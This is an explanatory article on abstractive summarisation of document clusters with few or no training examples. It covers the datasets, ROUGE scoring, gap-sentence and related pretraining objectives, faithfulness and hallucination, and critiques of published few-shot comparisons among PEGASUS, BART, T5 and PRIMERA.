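# Multi-document abstractive summarisation with few or no training examples, and its factual errors

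## The task, the terms and the ROUGE score

Multi-document summarisation means writing one short text that condenses several related documents, such as ten newswire reports of the same earthquake or the passages that several medical websites offer in answer to one question. Researchers call the set of documents behind one summary a cluster. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the cluster, while an abstractive one uses new wording, so it can combine facts from different documents in one sentence but can also state things that none of them contain. To train or test either kind, researchers need reference summaries, which people write from the same clusters at considerable expense. Goodwin, Savery and Demner-Fushman (2020), in *Flight of the PEGASUS?*, point out that the right summary depends on what the reader wants to know, so one passage may need several, and that the cost can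 be prohibitive in specialised fields such as healthcare. Much of the research has therefore gone into systems that need few or no reference summaries.

### What several documents add

A person who summarises one article can usually follow its order and assume that it is consistent, but can do neither with a cluster of articles. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) prints three news reports about Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, whom Canadian officials arrested in Vancouver. Two state the arrest outright, while the third mentions it only through a Chinese spokesman's demand for the release of "the detained person". One report dates the arrest to 1 December and another to Saturday, which was the same day. The American extradition request and Beijing's reaction each appear in only one report. A good summary mentions the arrest once, includes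 the extradition request and Beijing's reaction, and does not present the two dates as separate arrests.

Sources also disagree. *Narrative Consolidation* (2025) separates differences of viewpoint from contradictions of fact, which it attributes to facts that change (such as the rising death toll of a plane crash), outdated reports that stay in circulation beside newer ones, and reports that are wrong. How a summary should handle a conflict depends on its cause. A later death toll should normally replace an earlier one, but if two accounts of a politician's motives differ, both probably belong in the summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to build its summary on the facts that the articles share. Where the articles conflict on something important, such as a casualty figure, the model must give both versions with a brief attribution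 instead of adopting the one that most articles repeat.

Merging repeated facts can erase evidence that sources conflict. Software that looks for duplicate claims usually turns each claim into a vector of numbers and treats claims with nearby vectors as the same. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) notes that "30 killed" and "47 killed" have nearby vectors. Its system therefore merges two claims only when an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, classifies each claim as following from the other. Without that check, merging precision fell from 90 to 71 per cent.

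Some differences between sources only look like conflicts. *PRIMERA* (Xiao, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) shows a cluster of three reports on wildfires in Colorado. One report gives the number of evacuated homes as more than 2,000 and another as nearly 1,400. Both can be right, because the first figure is for the south-west of the state, around the San Juan National Forest, and the second is for Summit County. A summariser that treats them as competing counts of one evacuation, or assigns Summit County's figure to the San Juan forest, makes an error even though its sources are correct. The same two reports quote a fire officer, Richard Bustamante, with his title before his name in one and after it in the other, and the summariser has to recognise that both mean the same man.

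Linking mentions of the same person or event across documents is its own research problem, called cross-document coreference. Some systems run it as a separate step. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses it to join the event graphs of individual articles before a language model starts writing. The study of such links predates neural models. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) traces it to Cross-document Structure Theory, a line of work from 2000 onwards that modelled whether sentences from related documents were equivalent, elaborated on one another or conflicted.

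### Transformers, pretraining and fine-tuning

PEGASUS, BART, T5 and PRIMERA, the main models in the earlier research, are all encoder-decoder transformers. A transformer is a neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns each input token into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with a weighted mixture of the lists for all the other tokens, a step called self-attention. The numbers for "she" can therefore reflect a name from several sentences earlier. The decoder writes the summary one token at a time, using the encoder's numbers and the tokens already written to assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers commonly join the documents in a cluster end to end into one long input, which they often have to shorten. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PEGASUS*, fine-tuned their model on Multi-News with a limit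 of 1,024 input tokens, although Fabbri and colleagues counted about 2,100 words in the dataset's average cluster.

Pretraining comes first and needs no human summaries. The model learns by filling in missing parts of a text. In PEGASUS the missing parts are whole sentences, and the method is called gap-sentence generation. Zhang and colleagues used two collections of text, one of 350 million web pages, called C4, and another of 1.5 billion news and news-like articles. During pretraining a model learns grammar, style and a good deal of rough knowledge about the world, which later appears in its summaries whether or not the source contains it.

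Fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of source text and reference summary. For each pair, it adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words of the reference more probable given the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) note in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to the source. It rewards the model for matching the reference word by word, including anything in the reference that the source lacks.

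### Zero-shot and few-shot

In a zero-shot test, the model has not trained on the dataset used to test it. *Combining State-of-the-Art Models with Maximal Marginal Relevance* (2022) uses the term this way for a system whose component models had all never trained on the test dataset. A zero-shot model may still have practised summarising on other data. Goodwin and colleagues, for example, list summarisation among T5's pretraining tasks. Web-scale pretraining data may also include some of the test material. Zhang and colleagues checked four test sets against C4 and found substantial overlap for only one, the BBC dataset XSum, at 15 to 20 per cent of the examples. Removing those examples changed the scores by no more than 1 per cent.

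The meaning of "few-shot" has changed. In work on encoder-decoder models, it means fine-tuning on a handful of pairs. Goodwin and colleagues used 10. Xiao and colleagues used 10 or 100, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds because results from so few examples depend on which ones are drawn. With large language models, it means placing a few documents and their summaries in the prompt before the new cluster. The model's weights don't change, so the examples affect only the output for that prompt.

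The language model GPT-2, an early sign of the change, would summarise an article if the prompt contained "TL;DR", the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". It needed no examples, though it scored poorly. *Multi2* (2025) describes a field that had turned from modifying architectures to exploring prompting strategies. Two papers that both report few-shot results may therefore have used quite different methods, so comparing them needs some care. Examples also take up a lot of the prompt, because each one includes a whole cluster. At the average lengths in Multi-News, ten examples would take up some 24,000 words before the new cluster.

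### Faithful, factual, intrinsic, extrinsic

A summary is faithful if the source documents support every claim in it, and factual if its claims are true. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but not factual. A summary can also be factual without being faithful, for example if it adds a correct date from general knowledge that the sources don't support. Many papers use "factual" to mean "faithful". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), for example, uses "fact" in "factual error" to mean what the source contains.

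Hallucination is content that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues apply the term to any unsupported span of a summary, but exempt paraphrase and anything a reader could infer. Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but it describes Khan as the likely Labour opponent, and the mayor at the time was Boris Johnson. This is an intrinsic error, which contradicts or scrambles what the source contains. Another model produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as an extrinsic error, which adds something from outside the source, because the name does not appear in the article. They also class "2016" as extrinsic. One model and the journalist who wrote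 the reference summary both gave that year for the election, and it was correct, but the article does not contain it.

Researchers do not all distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors in the same way. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from, while the survey sorts them by whether the source contradicts them. If an article reports that the American regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, the survey classes "rejected" as intrinsic and a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, as extrinsic. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise classes an error as intrinsic when a summary moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Yet Rome does not appear in that source, just as Nigel does not appear in the article about Zac Goldsmith, so sorting by origin would make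 the error extrinsic. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from different studies may therefore differ partly because the studies define the terms differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the sources counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues argue that summarisers may draw on background knowledge if the resulting summary is better and true, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus. *Theoretical Foundations* takes a stricter view of summaries meant to keep to their input, treating any ungrounded content in them as unwelcome. A practical advantage of the stricter view is that anyone with the sources can check whether a summary is faithful to them, whereas checking whether it is true may require searching beyond them.

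These definitions were made for a single document and are harder to apply to a cluster. Suppose one article reports 30 deaths, another reports 47, and the summary gives 47 without comment. On a literal reading the summary is faithful, because one article supports the figure, but its readers would not learn that the other article contradicts it.

### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in research on summarisation with few or no training examples. The oldest come from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) and its successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), both evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

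| Dataset | Source | Documents per cluster | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2007 | Newswire, 45 topics | 25 | about 250 words |
| TAC 2009 | Newswire, 44 topics | 10 | about 100 words |
| TAC 2010 | Newswire, 46 topics | 10 | 100 words |
| MEDIQA | Health websites, 156 consumer questions | passages for one question | – |
| Multi-News | Articles cited by the news site newser.com | 2 to 10, mean 2.8 | mean 217 or 264 words |
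| WCEP-10 | News behind entries in Wikipedia's Current Events Portal | up to 10, mean 9.1 | mean 28 words |
| Multi-XScience | Abstracts of scientific papers | mean 4.4 | mean 105 words |

The figure of 25 for DUC 2007 comes from NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*; Goodwin and colleagues put it at 10. Four assessors each wrote a summary for every topic. The topics are demanding. For example, one that Dang used to present the task called for an account of which countries had signed the treaty banning land mines, how many had ratified it, which had refused and why, and how effective it had been. NIST's *TAC 2009 Summarization Track* adds the condition that the writer of an update summary must assume the reader already knows an earlier set of articles, so repeating old news is a kind of error even when the news is accurate. NIST's *TAC 2010 Guided Summary Task*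 assigns each topic to one of five categories, such as attacks or natural disasters, with a list of aspects that the summary must cover if the articles do.

MEDIQA has the most direct practical purpose. Its questions are ones that members of the public ask about their health, and its passages come from reliable websites (*Question-Driven Summarization of Answers to Consumer Health Questions*, 2020). In *Multi-XScience* (Lu, Dong and Charlin, 2020), the model receives a paper's abstract and the articles that the paper cites, and has to write the related-work section.

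Two of the larger datasets have features that matter for the study of errors. In Multi-News, 23,894 of the 44,972 training clusters contain only two articles. (Its two average lengths come from different papers, 264 words from Fabbri and colleagues and 217 from Xiao and colleagues.) In WCEP, Wikipedia's editors usually link a single article to each event, so Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal*, trained a classifier to find more coverage in a web archive. They read a sample of 350 added articles and found that 52 per cent were about the event, 30 per cent mentioned it but dealt mainly with something else, and 18 per cent did not mention it. They considered that noise acceptable because automatic news feeds have it too, but a model working on WCEP-10 may have to distinguish between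 events that should not be in the same cluster.

### How ROUGE works

Nearly every comparison on these datasets uses ROUGE, which stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Lin developed it because manual evaluation takes so much human effort. The 2004 paper *ROUGE* estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC would take over 3,000 hours.

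ROUGE-1 works on single words. For each word, take the number of times it occurs in the output or in the reference, whichever is smaller, and add these up to get the number of matches. Then:

Precision = matches ÷ words in the output

Recall = matches ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × matches ÷ (words in the output + words in the reference)

Lin defined the measure as recall alone, which extra words can raise but never lower. Most later papers report F1, which penalises padding, and multiply it by 100. Where there are several references, as in DUC and TAC, the ROUGE package scores the output against each one and keeps the highest score. It repeats this with a different reference left out each time and averages the results. This makes the comparison with human writers fair, because a human summary cannot be scored against itself.

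ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Lin shows the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words and one adjacent pair with it, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same scores, although in the second the gunman does the killing. ROUGE-L does better, giving 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom. None of the three measures compares the summary with the source documents.

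### A parrot and a terrier

An output in the appendix of the PEGASUS paper shows what this can lead to. It is a single-document case from XSum, in which each reference is the one-sentence introduction that a BBC journalist wrote for the article. Zhang and colleagues had a program choose the printed examples at random across a range of scores, so nobody picked this one for its strangeness. In the reference, someone has stolen an African Grey parrot valued at 900 from a pet shop in Caerphilly. In the model's version the animal is a Yorkshire terrier worth 100,000, and the shop is in Stoke-on-Trent. (The paper prints the sums without a currency sign.)

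Both sentences contain the run "has been stolen from a pet shop in". Those eight words are the only matches. The output has a second "a", at the beginning, but the reference has only one to match, and its opening "An" counts as a different word. The reference has seven words before the shared run and one after it, 16 in all. The output has 17, if the scorer splits "100,000" and "Stoke-on-Trent" at the punctuation. So:

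Precision = 8 ÷ 17 = 47.06 per cent

Recall = 8 ÷ 16 = 50.00 per cent

F1 = 2 × 8 ÷ (17 + 16) = 48.48 per cent

This is the published score. ROUGE-L is also 48.48 because the shared words appear in the same order. Seven word pairs match, out of 16 in the output and 15 in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 45.16. The same model averaged 47.21 on ROUGE-1 and 24.56 on ROUGE-2 across the whole XSum test set, so this sentence scored slightly above average on the first measure and far above average on the second, even though it has the wrong animal, price and town. Another printed example, about a football match, has the right scorer, number of goals and result, and it scored 50.00.

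The article is short and appears in full. Thieves took "the animal" from Silver Star Pets in Pengam, along with dog leads, fish tanks, pet food and other goods. The article doesn't name the species. The only sum of money it gives is 35,000, for the stolen equipment, and the only such place name is Pengam. It therefore doesn't support the parrot or the terrier, 900 or 100,000, Caerphilly or Stoke-on-Trent. The reference is still very likely factual, because the journalist presumably knew about the parrot, and Pengam is in the county borough of Caerphilly. The model lacked this information and had only an unnamed animal and a good deal of dog equipment to go on, so a terrier is an understandable guess.

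A faithful summary could have scored much worse. The model might have written, "Burglars broke into four units at the Britannia Enterprise Centre and took an animal and equipment." The article supports every part of that sentence. But the sentence shares only two words with the reference, "at" and "an", so its ROUGE-1 score is 12.50.

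## How PEGASUS, BART, T5 and PRIMERA are pretrained

Before PEGASUS, the model in the Yorkshire terrier example, was trained on BBC articles, Zhang and colleagues pretrained it to write sentences that a program had removed from a document. They expected a model to learn summarising faster, and from fewer examples, if its pretraining resembled summarising. Ordinary web pages don't come with summaries, so the program used some of each page's own sentences as a substitute. It removed them from the page because the model could otherwise have copied them and learned little else.

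### Gap-sentence generation

The program splits a document into sentences and scores each one by its ROUGE-1 F1 against all the others together:

Score(sentence) = ROUGE-1 F1(sentence, rest of the document)

PEGASUS replaces each of a document's highest-scoring sentences with a mask token and joins the removed sentences into what Zhang and colleagues call a pseudo-summary. The encoder receives the masked document, and the decoder learns to write the pseudo-summary one token at a time, the same objective that fine-tuning uses later.

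The score favours long sentences. It is an F1 score between one sentence and the rest of the document, so the denominator, their combined length, is the same for every sentence, and the ranking depends only on the number of matching words. In a 400-word article, a 30-word sentence with 24 words that recur elsewhere scores 2 × 24 ÷ 400 = 0.12, and its six unmatched words do not lower the score. A 12-word sentence scores only 0.06 even if every word in it recurs. The score also counts "of" as much as a name.

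Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing sentences. One version repeatedly added the sentence that most improved the selection's joint score, counting each distinct word only once. Two others ignored importance, one taking sentences at random and the other taking them from the beginning of the document. These tests used a smaller model with 223 million parameters, or weights, and selected 30 per cent of the sentences. The model was then fine-tuned on four datasets: XSum, CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with their publishers' bullet points as references), WikiHow (instructions) and Reddit (informal stories from the forum). The ROUGE-1 scores were as follows.

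| Pretraining exercise | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.83 | 38.27 | 32.48 | 15.89 |
| Filling in single masked words | 37.22 | 39.33 | 32.20 | 21.00 |
| Writing the first sentences | 39.22 | 41.70 | 35.30 | 23.48 |
| Writing random sentences | 39.28 | 41.80 | 36.27 | 24.04 |
| Writing top scorers, added one at a time, distinct words | 39.50 | 41.98 | 36.69 | 24.25 |
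| Writing top scorers, each scored separately | 39.79 | 41.79 | 36.58 | 24.36 |

Most of PEGASUS's gain from pretraining came from writing whole sentences, regardless of which ones were chosen. On XSum, pretraining with random sentences scored more than 8 points above no pretraining. Choosing important sentences added another half a point on XSum and nothing on CNN/Daily Mail. This small effect is a little surprising, because the selection rule makes the target look like a summary. Zhang and colleagues kept the rule that scores each sentence separately for their large model.

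Zhang and colleagues also varied the gap ratio, the share of sentences the program selects, from 15 to 75 per cent. The best value was 15 per cent for CNN/Daily Mail, 30 per cent for XSum and Reddit, and 45 per cent for WikiHow. On XSum, the ROUGE-1 score fell from 39.61 at a ratio of 30 per cent to 36.94 at 75 per cent. The researchers attribute this drop to the loss of context that the model needs to generate the missing sentences.

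The large PEGASUS model has 568 million parameters and takes up to 512 input tokens in pretraining, enough for a short news article. Its gap ratio is 45 per cent, but 20 per cent of the selected sentences stay visible in the input to encourage copying, which some datasets require. In a 20-sentence article, the model has to write all nine selected sentences, with about seven masked and about two left in place. Only 36 per cent of the article's sentences are therefore missing, close to the 30 per cent that worked well in the smaller model.

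### BART and T5

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained BART to repair damaged text. They hid 30 per cent of each document's tokens in spans of random length, three tokens on average, and replaced each span with a single mask token, so the model also had to work out how many tokens were missing. Some spans had a length of zero, so a mask token appeared where nothing was missing. They also shuffled the sentences. The decoder then wrote out the entire original document, most of which it could copy from the input.

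Lewis and colleagues compared kinds of damage by perplexity, which is lower the better a fine-tuned model predicts the human-written text. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity was 5.83 with hidden spans, 7.89 with shuffled sentences and 5.41 with both. On XSum, adding shuffling made no difference. BART did worse than a plain language model, which only learns to predict the next word, on one dataset of questions that call for long answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely determines the output.

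T5's pretraining task takes less computation because the model writes only the missing pieces. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, illustrates the task with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The program replaces "for inviting" and "last" with different markers, and the model has to produce each marker followed by the missing text. The surrounding words make "for inviting" fairly easy to recover, but "last" is harder because "next" would fit just as well. The final T5 models trained with 15 per cent of the tokens missing, in spans averaging three tokens.

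Unlike BART and PEGASUS, the original T5 models were also trained on supervised tasks during pretraining. T5 treats every task as text in and text out, with a short prefix that names the task, such as "translate English to German". The training mixture included translation, question answering and summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles, so T5 has already been trained to summarise before a "zero-shot" test. The T5 researchers found that such a mixture, followed by fine-tuning, worked about as well as pretraining on unlabelled text alone. It also let them track the model's scores on real tasks throughout training.

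### Fitting a cluster into one input

PEGASUS, BART and T5 were all pretrained on single passages of text. A cluster of documents is longer, and standard self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) limits most tokens to a window of neighbours, half on each side. Xiao and colleagues built PRIMERA on the encoder-decoder version of Longformer, which starts from BART's weights. They used a window of 512 tokens and an input of up to 4,096. At that full length, each encoder layer makes about 2.1 million comparisons (4,096 × 512) instead of 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096).

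Information can travel further than one window because each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input. With 256 tokens on each side and BART's 12 encoder layers, it can move 3,072 tokens in either direction, which is not quite the length of a full input. Longformer therefore gives a few chosen tokens global attention, which means that they attend to the whole input and every other token attends to them.

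Xiao and colleagues join the documents end to end, with a special separator token between them, and give the separators global attention so that information from one document can reach all the others. If the joined text exceeds 4,096 tokens, they cut each document to an equal share of that limit so that none is left out. Cutting off the end of the joined text instead gave worse results in their pilot experiments.

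### The Entity Pyramid

Xiao and colleagues pretrained PRIMERA on NewSHead, a collection of about 360,000 clusters of news articles without summaries. They also used gap-sentence generation, but chose the sentences by a different rule. PEGASUS's rule favours sentences whose words also appear in the rest of the input. In a cluster, the rest of the input includes other reports of the same event, which often repeat the same quotation. If two articles print a sentence word for word, PEGASUS's rule ranks it highly whether or not it is important.

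The new rule borrows from the Pyramid method, a way of grading summaries by hand in which a fact counts for more if more of the reference summaries contain it. Nobody could mark the facts by hand in hundreds of thousands of clusters, so Xiao and colleagues count named entities instead, such as people, places and dates. Their program works as follows:

1. It finds the named entities in the cluster and counts how many documents mention each one.
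2. It discards entities that only one document mentions and sorts the rest from most to least frequent.
3. For the most frequent entity, it collects every sentence that mentions it and selects the one with the highest Cluster ROUGE score.
4. It does the same for the next entity, and continues until it has enough sentences.

Cluster ROUGE compares a sentence s with each of the other documents separately and adds up the results:

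Cluster ROUGE(s) = Σ ROUGE(s, d), for every document d in the cluster that does not contain s

This sum leaves out any article that contains the same sentence word for word, so exact copies of a quotation don't raise its score. A sentence scores higher if it shares words with several of the remaining articles. The program uses these scores to choose 15 per cent of the cluster's sentences to mask. It copies another 15 per cent into the target but leaves them visible in the input, so PRIMERA can copy about half of the sentences it writes in pretraining.

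In the three reports on the Colorado wildfires, PEGASUS's rule selects a fire officer's warning that a single abandoned campfire could start a catastrophic fire, because two of the reports quote it. The rule scores each sentence separately, so both copies get nearly the same high score, and a program selecting several sentences would probably take both. Peper, Qiu and Wang (2023) say in *PELMS* that this is a general weakness of the rule and leads to repetitive output.

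The Entity Pyramid starts instead from the most frequent entity, which is Colorado. Xiao and colleagues print the scores of four candidate sentences.

| Report | Content of the sentence | Cluster ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires across tens of thousands of acres, thousands of evacuations | 0.107 |
| 2 | San Juan National Forest closed, more than 2,000 homes evacuated | 0.187 |
| 3 | Several wildfires in Colorado, thousands of home evacuations | 0.172 |
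| 3 | Nearly 1,400 homes evacuated in Summit County | 0.179 |

The program selects the sentence about the San Juan forest. Unlike the quotation, it gives the place and consequences of a fire, so it is a better target for a summariser. But the margins are narrow, and the sentence about several wildfires in the state, which arguably describes the whole cluster best, ranks only third. Xiao and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the selection rule. The Entity Pyramid gave higher ROUGE scores on Multi-News after fine-tuning on a few examples, but the comparison did not measure faithfulness.

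### Centrum and PELMS

Sentences taken from different places in different articles may not make a readable text. *Multi-Document Summarization with Centroid-Based Pretraining* (Puduppully, Jain and colleagues, 2022) includes a pseudo-summary built by PRIMERA's method. It begins by calling Lady Gaga "a fantastic person" without naming her. The next sentence is about Donald Trump's claim to have broken Elton John's attendance records, but doesn't name Trump, and his boast then appears twice. Puduppully and colleagues suspected that such targets harm a model most when it has few or no examples to correct it afterwards.

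Their own model, Centrum, learns to write a whole article. For each article x in a cluster, the program calculates its average similarity to the others:

Score(x) = (1 ÷ number of articles) × Σ ROUGE(x, y), for every other article y

ROUGE here is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The program removes the highest-scoring article, the centroid, and the model has to write it from the others. The target is coherent because a person wrote it as one piece. An article included in the cluster by mistake has little in common with the rest, so the program is unlikely to choose it. The method needs clusters of at least three articles, and Puduppully and colleagues also required a target of at least 250 tokens, which left them with about 45 per cent of NewSHead. Centrum's summaries tend to be long, so Puduppully and colleagues had to shorten them.

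Peper and colleagues doubt that one document can represent a cluster in which opinions differ, such as a set of restaurant reviews. They also consider entity matching too brittle, because it often fails to connect different phrases for the same thing. Their method, PELMS, turns each sentence into a vector and groups sentences with nearby vectors into topics, treating the largest topics as the most important. It ranks the sentences in each topic by their distance from its centre, ranks them again by how strongly an entailment model connects them with the topic's other sentences, and averages the two ranks. In one example, "the pizza was good" ranks second and first, averaging 1.5, while "the cheese pizza was great" ranks fourth and second, averaging 3. PELMS picks the first sentence, which is blander but supported by more of the reviews.

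The program then takes one sentence for each topic, using as few documents as possible so that the target reads coherently. It deletes these sentences from the input without leaving a mask token. Peper and colleagues argue that a mask token shows the model where a sentence is missing, which lets it rely on the neighbouring text instead of combining information from several documents. They also argue that leaving target sentences visible, as PEGASUS and PRIMERA do, encourages copying. They collected far more training text as well, over 3.6 million clusters of news, Wikipedia sources and reviews.

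### Details that the input does not contain

A selection rule based on shared words does not check whether the visible text contains the particular details that the model has to write. Once PRIMERA's program has masked the sentence about the San Juan forest, the target includes the figure of more than 2,000 homes. In the passages that Xiao and colleagues print, the only precise figure left is the one for Summit County, nearly 1,400. (They print the articles in abridged form, so the larger figure may occur elsewhere in them.) The training loss, which the model learns to reduce, is:

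Loss = −Σ log P(next target token | visible text, earlier target tokens)

The loss falls only when the model gives the actual words of the target a higher probability. Leaving out a number, or writing a more general statement that the visible text supports, does not lower it. When the input does not determine the number, the loss over many such examples is lowest if the model gives each possible number the probability with which it tends to occur in similar sentences, so the model does best by learning which details are plausible.

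ROUGE-based selection picks sentences that share many words with the rest of the input, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. In the 30-word sentence above, six words occurred nowhere else, and in a news report such words may well be a name, a sum of money or a town. Centrum's pretraining task probably contains more of these cases, since the model has to write an entire article, including any facts that appear only in that article.

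This suggests that gap-sentence pretraining may contribute to fabrication by teaching a model to supply plausible details that its input lacks, which it then continues to do when it summarises. Some indirect evidence supports this hypothesis. Lewis and colleagues observe that if the damage destroyed all the information in a text, BART's pretraining task would be the same as ordinary language modelling, in which only general plausibility guides the output. In an example from *Delta* (2025), a large language model is given a prompt about a mouldy banana with the word "mouldy" masked, and it falls back on the typical colour and calls the banana yellow. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) uses the same effect to train a hallucination detector. It feeds damaged sentences to BART, which fills the gaps with fluent words that may differ from the originals,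 and uses the results as artificial hallucinations. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) assumes that a model can generally predict faithful words from the input but not hallucinated ones. By that standard, part of what PEGASUS and PRIMERA learn to write in pretraining looks like hallucination.

There are also reasons to doubt this. Real summarisation inputs have no mask tokens, and a model could learn to invent details only where it sees one and to copy everywhere else. If so, PELMS and Centrum, which leave no mask token in the input, might be more prone to fabricate. The target sentences that PEGASUS and PRIMERA leave unmasked also give the model practice in keeping to its input. Fine-tuning may instead be the cause, because reference summaries also contain unsupported details, such as the African Grey parrot, and fine-tuning rewards the model for producing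 them.

ROUGE scores can't show which of these explanations is right, and most work on pretraining objectives has relied on them. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), which adds a factuality score to PEGASUS's selection rule, notes that few researchers had analysed how the objective affects factuality. A direct test would change only the pretraining objective, keep the model, training text and reference summaries the same, and count the unsupported details in the summaries before and after fine-tuning.

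## Zero-shot and few-shot comparisons scored by word overlap

Researchers have mainly judged these pretraining methods by ROUGE scores on datasets for which the models had few or no training examples. Most of the evidence comes from four comparisons, all of models that are now old. In each, scores rose with the first ten or so examples, sometimes steeply. Much of the rise probably came from learning how long a summary should be. Some of the published rankings also depend on details of the test.

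### PEGASUS on Multi-News

Reference summaries are scarce in practice, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the large PEGASUS model on the first 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training examples of 12 datasets. They also tested it with no fine-tuning. Only Multi-News had several source documents per summary.

| Training examples | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.54 | 10.52 | 18.67 |
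| 10 | 39.79 | 12.56 | 20.06 |
| 100 | 41.04 | 13.88 | 21.52 |
| 1,000 | 44.00 | 15.45 | 22.67 |
| 10,000 | 44.70 | 16.57 | 23.43 |

On Multi-News, PEGASUS with 1,000 training examples beat the previous best ROUGE-1 score of 43.47, from a model trained on the whole dataset. Its zero-shot score was already higher than the 34.36 of a smaller transformer trained on the full training set without pretraining, and the first ten examples added about 3 points. On XSum, where summaries are a single sentence, ten examples barely changed the score (19.27 to 19.39), but 100 examples doubled it to 39.07. PEGASUS may have needed less adjustment on Multi-News because the summaries there run to more than 200 words and are closer to the multi-sentence texts it generates in pretraining.

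In these runs PEGASUS received 512 tokens of each cluster, or roughly 400 words. Xiao and colleagues counted about 1,800 words in the average Multi-News cluster, and Peper and colleagues report 640 in the average article. If Zhang and colleagues joined the articles and cut off the end, PEGASUS usually received part of one article and none of the others. The scores are therefore weak evidence that it can combine several reports.

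The experiment also used more reference summaries than the number of training examples suggests. During fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues saved successive versions of the model and kept the one that did best on validation data, a separate set of examples. Choosing when to stop matters a good deal with ten training examples. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps with 256 examples in each, so by the end the model would have gone over each of the ten about 51,000 times. Multi-News has about 5,600 validation clusters with reference summaries, and Xiao and colleagues believe that Zhang and colleagues used all of them, which a hospital with only ten summaries could not do.

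Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, studied the same problem in prompted language models. Choosing prompts and settings without held-out examples worked only marginally better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with held-out examples. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated few-shot ability. For PEGASUS on Multi-News, though, the effect seems to have been small. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the ten-example test with only ten validation examples, the mean of the three ROUGE scores was 23.81, against 24.13 in the original. Their five runs had a standard deviation of 0.79, so the difference could easily be chance.

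It is also unclear whether the test articles were all new to the model. Zhang and colleagues pretrained this version of PEGASUS on HugeNews, their collection of news articles from 2013 to 2019, which could well include some of the articles in Multi-News. When they checked for test material in the pretraining text, they did not include HugeNews or Multi-News.

### BART, T5 and PEGASUS with ten examples

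Goodwin and colleagues compared three models on DUC 2007, TAC 2009, TAC 2010 and MEDIQA. They used 10 topics from each dataset for training and 4 to 6 for validation, which left 30 test topics in each newswire dataset and 141 test questions in MEDIQA. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the few-shot results.

| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Ten examples | Interval with ten examples |
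|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC 2007 | BART | 37.36 | 40.86 | 39.84 to 41.81 |
| | T5 | 21.21 | 36.35 | 34.96 to 37.66 |
| | PEGASUS | 26.36 | 36.02 | 34.63 to 37.33 |
| TAC 2009 | BART | 12.82 | 39.28 | 38.10 to 40.46 |
| | T5 | 29.97 | 38.36 | 36.92 to 39.85 |
| | PEGASUS | 25.69 | 38.96 | 37.64 to 40.17 |
| TAC 2010 | BART | 28.97 | 38.22 | 36.98 to 39.41 |
| | T5 | 27.01 | 34.13 | 32.72 to 35.77 |
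| | PEGASUS | 24.87 | 36.31 | 34.95 to 37.63 |
| MEDIQA | BART | 33.51 | 37.65 | 35.07 to 40.37 |
| | T5 | 31.09 | 38.56 | 35.94 to 41.13 |
| | PEGASUS | 29.75 | 37.02 | 33.86 to 40.33 |

Goodwin and colleagues state in their abstract that after ten examples there was no statistically significant difference in summary quality, but their 95 per cent intervals contradict this on two of the four datasets. On DUC 2007, the bottom of BART's interval (39.84) is above the top of T5's (37.66) and PEGASUS's (37.33). On TAC 2010, BART's interval is entirely above T5's but overlaps with PEGASUS's. When two 95 per cent intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. The body of the paper is more accurate than the abstract, as it describes BART as the best model on both of those datasets and limits the finding of no significant difference to TAC 2009 and MEDIQA.

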